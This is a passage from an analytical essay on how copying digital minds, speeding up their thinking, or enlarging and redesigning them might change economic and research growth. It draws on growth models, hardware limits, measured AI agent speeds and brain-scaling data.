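Earnings would probably fall as copies multiplied. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note that people can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it, which could drive wages down towards the cost of running a digital mind. Earnings would hold up only if energy, machinery and everything else the workers use grew as fast as the number of workers.

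The formula also assumes that new hardware starts work as soon as someone pays for it. If it starts 18 months later, the doubling time in the first row rises from 10 months to 22. An economy that doubles every month would double 18 times during that delay, so an economy 262,144 times smaller would have had to pay for the hardware starting work today. Hanson's monthly doubling therefore requires factories and data centres that can be built in weeks, however profitable the workers are.

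### The Duplicator

The AK model leaves out new ideas. In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky adds them by imagining a machine that instantly copies adults. Population growth would again depend on output, restoring the old feedback loop between people and ideas.

In his example, 100 people produce 100 units of output in the first year. Every 10 units yield one more copy, and the 100 people have five ideas that together raise productivity by 5%. In the second year, 110 people therefore produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in total. If the number of ideas stays proportional to the number of people, output passes 200 in year 6, 400 in year 9, 800 in year 11, 1,600 in year 13 and 3,200 in year 14.

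Karnofsky thinks a real Duplicator could make the economy double every year or even every month until it reached physical limits. His example shows why growth would speed up, but how fast it grows depends on the numbers he chose. In the example, a copy always takes 10 units to make and the thousandth idea helps as much as the first, though he acknowledges that ideas may get harder to find.

### Copying what a mind has learned

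A copy of a digital mind has the original's skills as well as its design. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon explored this while drafting *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), calling a set of copies of one digital mind a "copy clan". Suppose a clan of a million identical workers sends one copy on a summer training course while the rest keep working. Afterwards, copies of the trained worker replace all the others. The course costs about as much as it would for one person, but it improves a million workers, so the return is roughly a million times larger.

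Copying makes far more training worthwhile. In a clan of a million copies, a lesson that raises everyone's productivity by 1% would add as much output as 10,000 extra workers. The clan could spend 10,000 years of copies' time working out that lesson and make up the lost work within a year.

A clan can also experiment. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky suggests that a digital person could make hundreds of copies to try different ways of learning a skill, then copy the most successful one. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. So the first hundred attempts bring most of the benefit, if someone can tell which was best.

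Genes pass on a body's design but nothing that the parents learned. Teaching passes on what people have learned, but slowly and incompletely. Copying a digital mind transfers its design and everything it has learned at once, including its mistakes, its bad habits and skills that nobody could put into words.

Copying is worse than sexual reproduction or teaching at combining what different individuals have. A child inherits genes from two parents, and a pupil can learn from many teachers. If one copy studies law and another studies chemistry, copying them can produce any number of lawyers and chemists, but not a mind trained in both. Sotala suggests that digital minds could share individual skills, but only to the extent that a skill can be separated from the rest of the mind. AI developers can also train a new system on records of what all the copies did, though this takes much longer than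 copying.

### Chips, electricity and factories

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that AI chips add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Better value for money accounts for only about a 1.3-fold increase a year, so most of the growth has come from higher spending.

That spending cannot keep growing at this rate unless AI pays for it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%. Six more doublings would take it to about 90%. In June 2026, Epoch also found that the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow later that year. The present growth therefore comes from investors moving resources into computing from the rest of the economy, and not yet from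 the loop in the worked example, where digital workers earn the money for more hardware.

Chip production also depends on a few suppliers that have to expand together. TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of the specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Fortune (2026) reports that a new chip factory can cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, and that manufacturers are reluctant to expand in case demand collapses. Production is slow even in existing factories. In its estimates of chip supply, Epoch AI assumes a lag of 12 weeks for a chip's logic parts and 8 weeks for packaging and memory. Hanson's range of weeks to months may be right for many kinds of machinery, but it looks optimistic for the hardware that digital workers would run on.

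The largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years. Since mid-2024, the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months. By late 2025, all AI data centres together had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that the buildings, cooling and other equipment roughly double this. If each digital worker needed one chip, a billion of them would use about two terawatts, more than half of the electricity the world now generates. Chips' energy efficiency doubles only about every 2.7 years.

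Karnofsky argues that digital minds could overcome these limits without being able to do every human job. They would only have to increase the supply of computers, which requires mining, chip design, manufacturing and energy. Designing chips is purely intellectual work, and he thinks robots could in principle do the rest. I find this plausible in the long run, but the robots would have to come from factories, and today's industry would have to build the first of those factories at its usual pace.

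### Work that more copies would not speed up

Some processes take a fixed amount of time however many workers are available. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI systems, gives two examples in a paper covered by The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. However intelligent workers are, they cannot learn a drug's effects over decades without waiting, or hold an election before the constitution allows. Digital workers would also need human consent for many things, such as enrolling patients in drug trials or building a power station next to a town.

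Copies of the same mind will also tend to make the same mistakes. If n copies estimate something independently, averaging their answers reduces the variance of the error n-fold. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the copies are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent minds. With ρ at 0.5, a million copies are worth two independent minds, and with ρ at 0.1 they are worth ten. This matters little for routine work such as answering a million customers, where each copy has a separate job. It matters much more in research, where a million copies might all overlook the same idea. Giving the copies different training would help, and Karnofsky imagines copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna becoming physicists and computer scientists. But separately trained copies can no longer share everything they learn simply by copying, so a clan has to give up some of one advantage to gain the other.

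### How well current AI systems fit the premise

AI companies already run large numbers of copies. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. The capacity to run such agents is growing faster than computing capacity, with a 4.6-fold increase over a year compared with 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

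These agents are not yet equivalent to 30,000 employees. By Anthropic's measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. The company describes a future in which 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more, but The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If the tasks left to people take as much work as before, 100 people can do the work of 10,000 only if AI takes over 99% of it.

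The need for supervision also affects the price of each completed task:

cost per completed task = (computation + human checking) / success rate

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time, and each attempt uses $20 of computation and half an hour of checking by someone paid $60 an hour. Each completed task then costs $100 on average. Making computation 90% cheaper would lower that to $64, while an agent that always succeeded would lower it to $50 at the original price of computation.

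Epoch found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But Fortune reports that agents use far more computation per task than earlier systems, and that some companies already pay more for AI than they used to pay for the human labour it was meant to assist. Spending can rise while prices fall because companies tend to use the savings to attempt harder tasks. These companies may be getting more work done, so each task doesn't necessarily cost more than it did with human workers, but their spending suggests that human-level work from AI isn't yet reliably cheap.

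AI ability is also uneven. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a model that could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what the evaluation organisation METR could measure. On a test of rerunning the analysis behind published research, AI systems improved from about 20% in 2024 to near-perfect scores fifteen months later. But Anthropic finds that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, and a separate Anthropic study found that coding agents do better work for users who understand the subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest on Epoch's mathematics index in September 2026 but was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

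In Hanson's model, this looks like the earlier stage, in which computers do some jobs and make people more productive at the rest. Rapid growth comes later, when machines can replace people in nearly all jobs. Fast progress on benchmarks suggests the later stage may be getting closer, but benchmarks rarely include the supervision that people still provide.

### The state of brain emulation

A brain emulation would avoid the problem of uneven ability, because an accurate copy of a competent person could do all the intellectual work that the person can. But emulation is much further away. In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone does not show how strong each connection is or how it changes with learning.

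Hardware has also fallen behind expectations. Sotala cites a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that running an emulation at human speed would most likely take between 10^18 and 10^25 operations per second. They expected a million dollars to buy the lower amount by about 2019 and the higher amount by 2044. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second, so even the lower amount would take 500 of them. At $50,000 each, they would cost $25 million in 2026. The higher amount would cost about $250 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output.

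In 2008, Hanson expected emulations to arrive before designed AI, which now looks very unlikely. This weakens his growth forecasts, even though the models don't depend on how the minds are made. Treating one copy as one worker is reasonable for an emulated person, but for current AI systems, the value of another copy depends heavily on the task and on how much human attention it needs.

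## What faster serial thinking would change

Copying multiplies the number of minds without making any of them think faster. Earlier transitions had the same limitation. The brains of hunters, farmers and engineers all worked at about the same speed, so growth came from more people, better tools and better ways of sharing ideas. Writing and computers sped up certain steps, such as looking up a fact or multiplying two numbers, but people took as long as before to decide what to look up or multiply next.

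Serial speed, the rate at which one mind completes steps that must follow one another, has not changed much since humans appeared, so there is no growth record to extrapolate from. The closest precedent is the shift from natural selection to human thought, which Vinge compares. But that shift replaced one kind of search with another, whereas a digital mind could run faster without changing in any other way.

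### The speed of brains and chips

Signals travel along nerve fibres at 75 metres a second or less, and over a million times faster in a computer. A neuron also needs several milliseconds to respond to its inputs. A person can recognise a face in about half a second, which leaves time for only about 100 neural steps in a row. Brains can do this because billions of neurons work at once.

Signal speed alone is a poor guide to how fast a digital mind would think, because a computer may need a huge number of steps for one thought. Language models are a better guide. They generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Generating N tokens the ordinary way therefore takes N sequential runs of the model, as *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* (2025) explains.

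In each run, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a simple ceiling from this:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the model

For example, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, and Nvidia's A100 chip reads 2,039 gigabytes a second, so one chip can write at most about 145 tokens a second for one user.

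Developers can split a larger model across many chips that read their parts at the same time. *LIMINAL* (2025) calculates that Llama-405B, with 405 billion weights, could reach about 750 tokens a second for one user on the best systems of the time. Memory four times as fast would raise this to between 1,500 and 2,800, and reaching 10,000 would require new algorithms. People speak at about three tokens a second, so 750 is more than 200 times as fast. But an AI system may write thousands of tokens to solve a problem that a person solves in a few sentences.

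Chips that share a model also have to exchange results, and the delay adds up. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) finds that this delay is the main obstacle to speed when texts are short, and that doubling memory bandwidth would cut the time per token by 20% or less in that case. *LIMINAL*'s more optimistic figures are for very long texts, where the chips have to read much more data from memory. Speed might also double, at the same cost per token, if a small model guessed several tokens ahead and the large one checked them all at once.

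### Why faster minds differ from more minds

Adding people often can't substitute for faster thinking, because if each step of a task needs the result of the last, a hundred people can't finish it much sooner than one. If a five-year doctorate consisted entirely of thinking, a student who thought 100 times as fast would finish it in 18 days. Adding 99 students of ordinary speed would save much less time. Faster thinking can usually substitute for more people, however, since a mind 100 times faster could do 100 people's separate jobs one after another.

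Growth economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power, λ, that is at most 1. When λ is below 1, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains, researchers are "stepping on toes", because they duplicate one another's work or have to spend time coordinating. The difference from speed can be large:

| λ | Output from 100 times as many researchers | Output from researchers 100 times as fast |
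|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | up to 100 times |
| 0.7 | 25 times | up to 100 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | up to 100 times |
| 0.3 | 4 times | up to 100 times |

If research output rises with the square root of the number of researchers (λ = 0.5), matching a hundredfold gain in thinking speed would take 10,000 times as many researchers.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) preferred "two experts in the same head" to two in the same room. Scientists communicate mostly in words, which carry little of what each of them knows. Solomonoff was describing a machine with more capacity, but a faster mind has a similar advantage, since it remembers its earlier work and doesn't have to explain it to a colleague.

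Small differences in speed would also add up. Sotala points out that a mind running 10% faster gains more than a month of thinking time every year, and claims that it would outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. That claim is too strong for work that depends on luck or slow experiments, but plausible for a race to finish a long proof.

Today's chips, however, make it much easier to run more copies of a model than to run one copy faster. Most of an A100's calculating units sit idle while it reads a model's weights, but the chip can use each weight it reads for many conversations at once. By the estimates in *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), the calculating units could handle about 10,000 tokens a second in total for the 7-billion-weight model, roughly 70 times the limit for a single conversation. No individual conversation would go faster. With λ at 0.5, 70 copies would produce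 only about eight times as much research as one, but they would need hardly any more hardware.

### The speed explosion

Suppose that digital minds design faster computers and then run on them. Each generation of computers should arrive sooner than the last, an idea that Chalmers calls a speed explosion and traces to Solomonoff. He quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, in which computing speed doubles every two years as the designers experience time. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

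2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the designers would think 1,024 times as fast as at first, and less than two days of the four years would remain. Chalmers also supposes that each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before. Ten generations would then make the designers only 2.6 times as intelligent, so nearly all of the acceleration in his example comes from speed. He accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

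Solomonoff's own equations describe something slightly different:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with the human community as 1. x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on AI. A is set so that human researchers alone would double x every four years. Spending adds artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the next dollar adds more of them.

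If each year's budget could buy a second community at the starting price (R = 1), c would reach infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought the community could well grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

Faster researchers and more researchers have the same effect in these equations, because Solomonoff assumed that doubling the community doubles the rate of progress. If the rate of progress rose only with the square root of the community's size, c would still reach infinity, but with R = 1 it would take about nine and a half years.

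The four-year series needs three stronger assumptions:

1. Each doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each took one and a half times as much as the last, the series would add up to eight years. If each took twice as much, doublings would come every two years for ever.
2. Thinking is the only thing that takes time. If manufacturing each new generation of chips took six months, doublings could never come faster than that.
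3. The designers think faster on the new hardware.

Solomonoff was aware of the first problem. He noted that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, had arrived in time, and that relying on undiscovered technologies was a matter of faith.

The third assumption has not held up well. The 2008 processors Yudkowsky described took two billion steps a second, and Nvidia's H100 runs at just under two billion cycles a second. Chips have improved greatly since then, mostly by doing more calculations at once. Sotala noticed this trend in 2012 and suggested that extra parallel power might let a mind consider more things at once without thinking faster. Better memory and algorithms can still speed up AI systems, but doubling computing power no longer implies doubling serial speed.

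### Waiting for experiments

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl analysed how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. His formula also works for research. If a share w of a project consists of waiting and everything else goes s times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

| Share spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking infinitely fast |
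|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| One tenth | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| One hundredth | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Computers are a partial precedent. They have made arithmetic billions of times faster since the 1940s, yet economic growth has not accelerated, which makes sense if arithmetic was only a small part of most work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives a similar example from chip design. If writing a candidate design takes a fifth of the total time and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole job is only 1.235 times faster. The numbers are illustrative, and the gain would be larger if AI also sped up testing and debugging.

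*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to decisions that only a person can make and concludes that adding AI agents does not help with them. A digital mind with all of a human's abilities would remove that limit, but not the limit set by the experiments.

Fast thinkers could shorten even the wait for experiments, by using robots or finding a smaller experiment that answers the same question. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates that advanced AI could plausibly speed up intellectual tasks by at most about 100-fold and physical ones by at most about 25-fold, based on the best results in specific, often favourable settings. At those rates, a project whose time was split evenly between the two would go 40 times faster. But if 5% of the original time went on something nobody can hurry, such as waiting for mice to age,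 the gain would fall to about 14-fold.

A fast researcher can also start other projects while waiting for experiments. Someone who thinks 100 times faster could complete 100 times as many projects, even if each one still takes half as long as before. But this would require about 100 times as many experiments, and therefore many more laboratories or chips. Running projects in parallel would also be of limited use where one project depends on the results of another.

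An explosion in thinking speed would be apparent only by an outside clock, though that is the clock that matters to everyone except the fast minds themselves. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines digital minds living in a simulated world. If faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, nothing changes for the inhabitants, except that the real world appears to slow down if they can see it. Similarly, the designers in the four-year series would see computing speed double every two years by their own clocks, as it always had.

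A mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not would notice them seeming to slow down. At 100 times human speed, it would wait a subjective century for the results of a one-year drug trial. Hutter expects the extra time for reflection to improve its decisions, but suspects there is a limit to how much any mind can do with limited information.

### How fast AI systems work now

Measured speeds of current AI systems range from much faster than people to much slower. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared AI agents with human workers in a range of occupations. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about eight and a half times as fast. They also took 96.4% fewer actions, perhaps because a short program can replace many clicks and keystrokes. The comparison excludes the time people may need to check the agents' work.

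Agents are slow at using software made for people. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) reports that agents could take tens of minutes on desktop tasks that people finish in a few minutes. Most of the delay came from calling large models to plan and judge progress, and even the best agents took at least 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

More recent tests also found that agents work more slowly than people. In *OSExpert* (2026), agents took roughly 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on complex tasks, because they replanned after every change on the screen and kept repeating failed steps. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested simpler operations on interface components such as menus. The fastest set-up took 3.7 times as long as people and the slowest 21.5 times, although both used small versions of their developer's models.

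Whether AI has an eightfold speed advantage or a twentyfold disadvantage depends mostly on the kind of work. Writing code suits a system that produces text quickly, whereas using a mouse requires it to look, plan and act hundreds of times in sequence. Developers can avoid some of these steps by giving agents direct access to software, so the slow results probably reflect today's interfaces more than how fast AI can think.

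Time saved can also overstate the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to measure how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked, because the two can differ if AI changes which tasks people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes when it would otherwise have taken far longer. The time saved would be large, but without AI the researcher might not have thought the dashboard worth building.

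HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that at Anthropic, Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment at superhuman speed but is much weaker at judging which problems are worth solving. By Amdahl's law, choosing problems will limit the pace of research more as the other steps get faster.

### What speed would be worth in AI research

Nobody has been able to run an AI laboratory staffed entirely by fast digital minds, so estimates of what they would achieve rely on judgment. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate. This is 900 times as much intellectual labour, yet the researchers expected far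 smaller gains:

| Researcher | Progress that would happen sooner | Speed-up | Share of waiting that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' worth in 4 or 5 | 2 to 2.5 times | 38–48% |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 times | 28% |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 | 20 times | 2% |
| 4 | 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 times | 28–38% |
| 5 | 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 | 5 to 10 times | 7–17% |

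The last column applies Amdahl's formula to thinking that is 30 times faster, assuming the extra copies add nothing. The conversion is rough, but it shows how much the researchers disagreed about what share of AI research faster thinking would not speed up.

Most of the researchers named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint, but they disagreed about how much of that time better planning could save. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold. Small experiments can mislead, since some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which may improve GPT-3 but not the much smaller GPT-2. Researcher 4 expected three years' worth of progress to come ten times faster but ten years' worth only about three times faster, possibly because the easier gains would run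 out.

Forethought found these five people through professional contacts and regards their views as most typical of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents did much research.

A thought experiment by Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, tries to get around the difficulty of imagining very fast researchers by asking about very slow ones. It compares three companies with the same total computing power:

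| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work in | One week | One year | 50 years |
| Employees | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Researchers | None above today's median | As at a leading AI company | All as good as the best |

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp. If losing that much speed, staff and talent slows progress at least tenfold, then gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speedup of about 20 times.

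Even this assumes that something limits the company's progress. The comparison sets λ at 0.3, so 50 times as many employees multiply progress by only about 3.2. If 50 times the speed multiplied progress by 50, the two together would multiply it by about 160, before counting any improvement in talent. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in the assumed speed, which leaves a factor of about 17 for faster thinking and better coordination.

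The argument depends on whether gains and losses are symmetrical. A farm with a hundredth of the water would grow much less wheat, but 100 times more water would hardly help without more land. AI companies may be in the same position, because they have adapted their methods to the researchers and chips they have. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than humans could make the same objection about reaching human speed, and the aliens would be wrong. Greenblatt and Lifland also point out that computing power for AI research has remained useful as it has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012.

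That growth is weaker evidence than it looks. The largest experiments have grown along with the available computing power, so researchers may not be able to run many more of them than before. If progress depends on how many experiments they can run at close to the size of the best current models, much faster researchers would still have to wait for each result. If they could learn nearly as much from small experiments, they would wait much less, and Greenblatt's 20-fold estimate would be more plausible.

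## What larger or redesigned minds would change

Copying a digital mind or running it faster leaves the mind unchanged. Developers could also enlarge it by adding more parts, or redesign it so that the parts work differently. Human evolution did both at once, so it is hard to tell from the human case how much either change adds on its own.

### What has kept brains small

The best-known limit on brain size is birth. Walking upright is supposed to favour a compact pelvis, but a baby with a large head needs a roomy one. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* recounts that the anthropologist Washburn named this conflict and suggested that it is why human newborns are so immature.

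The birth canal now seems to limit brain size less strictly than previously thought. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, measured birth canals in three dimensions because earlier comparisons had relied on a measurement that suits only humans. Humans have the tightest fit of any living ape, but bushbabies and several monkeys have tighter ones. A newborn squirrel monkey's head is larger than the opening it must pass through, and in one captive colony 16% of infants were stillborn. *Humans are not unique* finds difficult births throughout the placental mammals. Yudkowsky adds that some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. So larger brains probably made babies more dangerous to deliver, but birth didn't set a firm limit on brain size.

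Energy may have mattered more. Neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) that rodent and primate brains both need about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so it uses about 516 kilocalories a day, roughly 360 of them for neurons that an orangutan-sized ancestor did not have. During childhood the brain takes over 60% of the body's resting energy, according to *From fossils to mind*. Great apes already spend up to eight hours a day finding food, so Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could get enough energy for the extra neurons only once they cooked.

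*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* disputes the cooking hypothesis. The calculation behind that hypothesis used feeding rates from ten primate species that live mostly on plants, whereas early humans probably ate more meat and fat. Both sides agree that extra neurons need extra food.

More food would only partly solve the problem of slow signals. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* explains that a nerve fibre twice as thick uses twice the energy but carries signals only about 40% faster. Thicker fibres also take up more space, which pushes the regions they connect further apart. Thinner fibres would save space, but below about 150 to 200 nanometres they fire by accident, because the random opening of a single channel in the cell membrane can set off a signal. Many fibres in the human cortex are already close to that size.

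By Herculano-Houzel's figures, a primate cortex with ten times as many neurons has about 30% fewer long-range connections per neuron. But each connection is about 75% longer on average, and the wiring as a whole takes up 13 times the volume.

### Neurons and brain size

Researchers long assumed that two brains of the same size hold about the same number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports what she and her colleagues found when they turned brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counted them. Brain mass rises with the number of neurons raised to some power, and the power differs between groups of mammals. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* adds a figure for even-toed hoofed animals, such as pigs and antelopes:

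| Group | Power | Growth in brain mass for ten times the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rodents | 1.55 | 35-fold |
| Even-toed hoofed animals | 1.37 | 24-fold |
| Primates | 1.06 | 11-fold |

Rodent species with more neurons also have larger neurons, while primate neurons stay about the same size across species. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain therefore has 3.7 billion neurons, while the 75-gram brain of a capybara, a giant rodent, has only 1.6 billion. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 35 kilograms.

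The primate rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a brain of 1.5 kilograms, close to the 86 billion in a human brain. The human brain therefore has about as many neurons as an ordinary primate brain enlarged to its size. But enlargement alone may not have made humans intelligent, because two brains with equal numbers of neurons can be wired differently. Yudkowsky thinks wiring accounts for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. An organ can change size quickly under strong selection, so he would have expected evolution to produce humans much sooner if a fourfold enlargement of an early hominid's brain had been enough.

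The birth canal would not limit the size of a digital mind, and its owners could buy more electricity. The human brain runs on about 25 watts, so a single 1,000-watt AI chip uses as much power as 40 brains. Distance would also be less of a constraint, because light in an optical fibre travels 400 kilometres in the roughly two milliseconds a fast nerve signal takes to cross a 15-centimetre brain. A digital mind could therefore be enormous, but its size would still slow it down, since a processor could take four million steps in those two milliseconds. Delays between chips already limit how fast AI models generate text.

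### Brain size and ability among people

People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. Older estimates of the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.4. The largest meta-analysis, published by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues in 2022, used data on more than 26,000 people and puts most reasonable estimates in the mid-0.20s. At a correlation of 0.25, brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores, and someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score about four IQ points higher.

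Even that small effect may not come entirely from brain size, since good childhood nutrition could increase both brain size and scores. Comparing siblings removes some such influences. Herculano-Houzel cites a small study from 2000 that found no significant correlation within families, but in 2019 James Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 among 1,022 people.

Yudkowsky points out that a brain 25% larger than average cannot by itself produce superintelligence, because some people have such brains and are not superintelligent. John von Neumann, whom many of his colleagues considered the cleverest person they knew, did not seem to need a brain twice the normal size. Among people, other differences therefore matter much more to intelligence than brain volume. We can infer little from this about a mind ten or a thousand times larger, because no human has one.

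### What larger AI models gain

AI developers have tested enlargement over a far wider range. They usually measure a language model's prediction error, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula:

error = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text. For DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives an error of 1.94. Using ten times as many weights and ten times as much text would take about a hundred times the computation and lower the error to 1.81. The typical probability of the correct token would rise from 14% to 16%, and no increase in weights or text could raise it above 18.5%.

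Returns diminish steeply when measured by prediction error, but that is a poor guide to usefulness. Some of the remaining error concerns things nobody needs a model to guess, such as which name a novelist will choose. A small improvement can also matter a great deal in long tasks. If a task fails at the first mistake, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693.

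Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models the plan and all the knowledge needed for a simple task, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Larger models completed many more steps, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. The models completed fewer steps than the simple calculation predicts, because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Making the models larger did not fix this problem, but letting them reason before each answer greatly reduced it.

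Extra training can also make a model more capable without making it larger. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded an existing model for correct answers to problems that a program could check. The model's success rate on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it learned to write much longer chains of reasoning. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 86.7%, but required 64 times the computation per problem.

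Gains like these are easiest to get where answers are easy to check. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema and colleagues, 2025) even describes tasks, such as simple counting questions with irrelevant details, on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. By 2026 the best systems could handle tasks that take people 16 hours, but their developers had increased size, training and computation per answer together while improving the algorithms, so this success does not show how much size contributed.

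### Spending a fixed computing budget

A larger mind usually needs more computation for each step of thought. On the same hardware it must run more slowly or in fewer copies. If the computation rises in proportion to size, then

copies × speed × size = a constant

Take the lowest of the estimates that Sotala cites for a brain emulation, 10^18 operations a second, and a budget of 10^21, about what one of today's largest data centres provides. The constant is then 1,000, with human speed and human size each counted as 1:

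| Size of each mind | Copies at human speed | Speed with ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 times human |
| 10 | 100 | 10 times human |
| 100 | 10 | human |
| 1,000 | 1 | a tenth of human |

Whether larger minds are worth running depends on what else the same hardware could do. Making minds ten times larger leaves room for a tenth as many copies. If research output rises with the square root of the number of researchers, that cut reduces output only 3.2-fold, so the larger minds are worth having if each does more than 3.2 times as much research as a smaller one. If the hardware could instead run the smaller minds ten times faster, and research were limited only by thinking, the larger minds would have to be more than ten times as productive.

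Training involves a similar choice, because the computation it requires rises with both the size of the model and the amount of text. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much computation as the earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on most tests and took less computation to run. A bigger mind can therefore be a worse use of the same computation, even before counting the extra copies a smaller one would allow.

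### Redesigning a mind

Enlarging a mind adds more of the same kind of thinking, while redesigning it changes what each unit of hardware can do. Sotala gives an example from ordinary software, in which computers became 43 million times faster at solving one production-planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Better algorithms may not improve general intelligence as much, since a planning problem has a precise definition and an answer that anyone can check.

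Brain emulations would be hard to redesign, since they would be no easier to understand than brains. Muehlhauser and Salamon suggest starting with changes that imitate known treatments. For example, magnetic stimulation of part of the frontal cortex can improve working memory, so adjusting how easily the simulated neurons there fire might do the same. They also mention changing simulated glucose levels and adding fast connections between distant regions, which would remove a physical limit on brains. Sotala notes that an emulation could try thousands of changes on copies of itself and delete the copies that got worse, although some harm might show only after a long time. Such experiments would also be disturbing if the copies were conscious.

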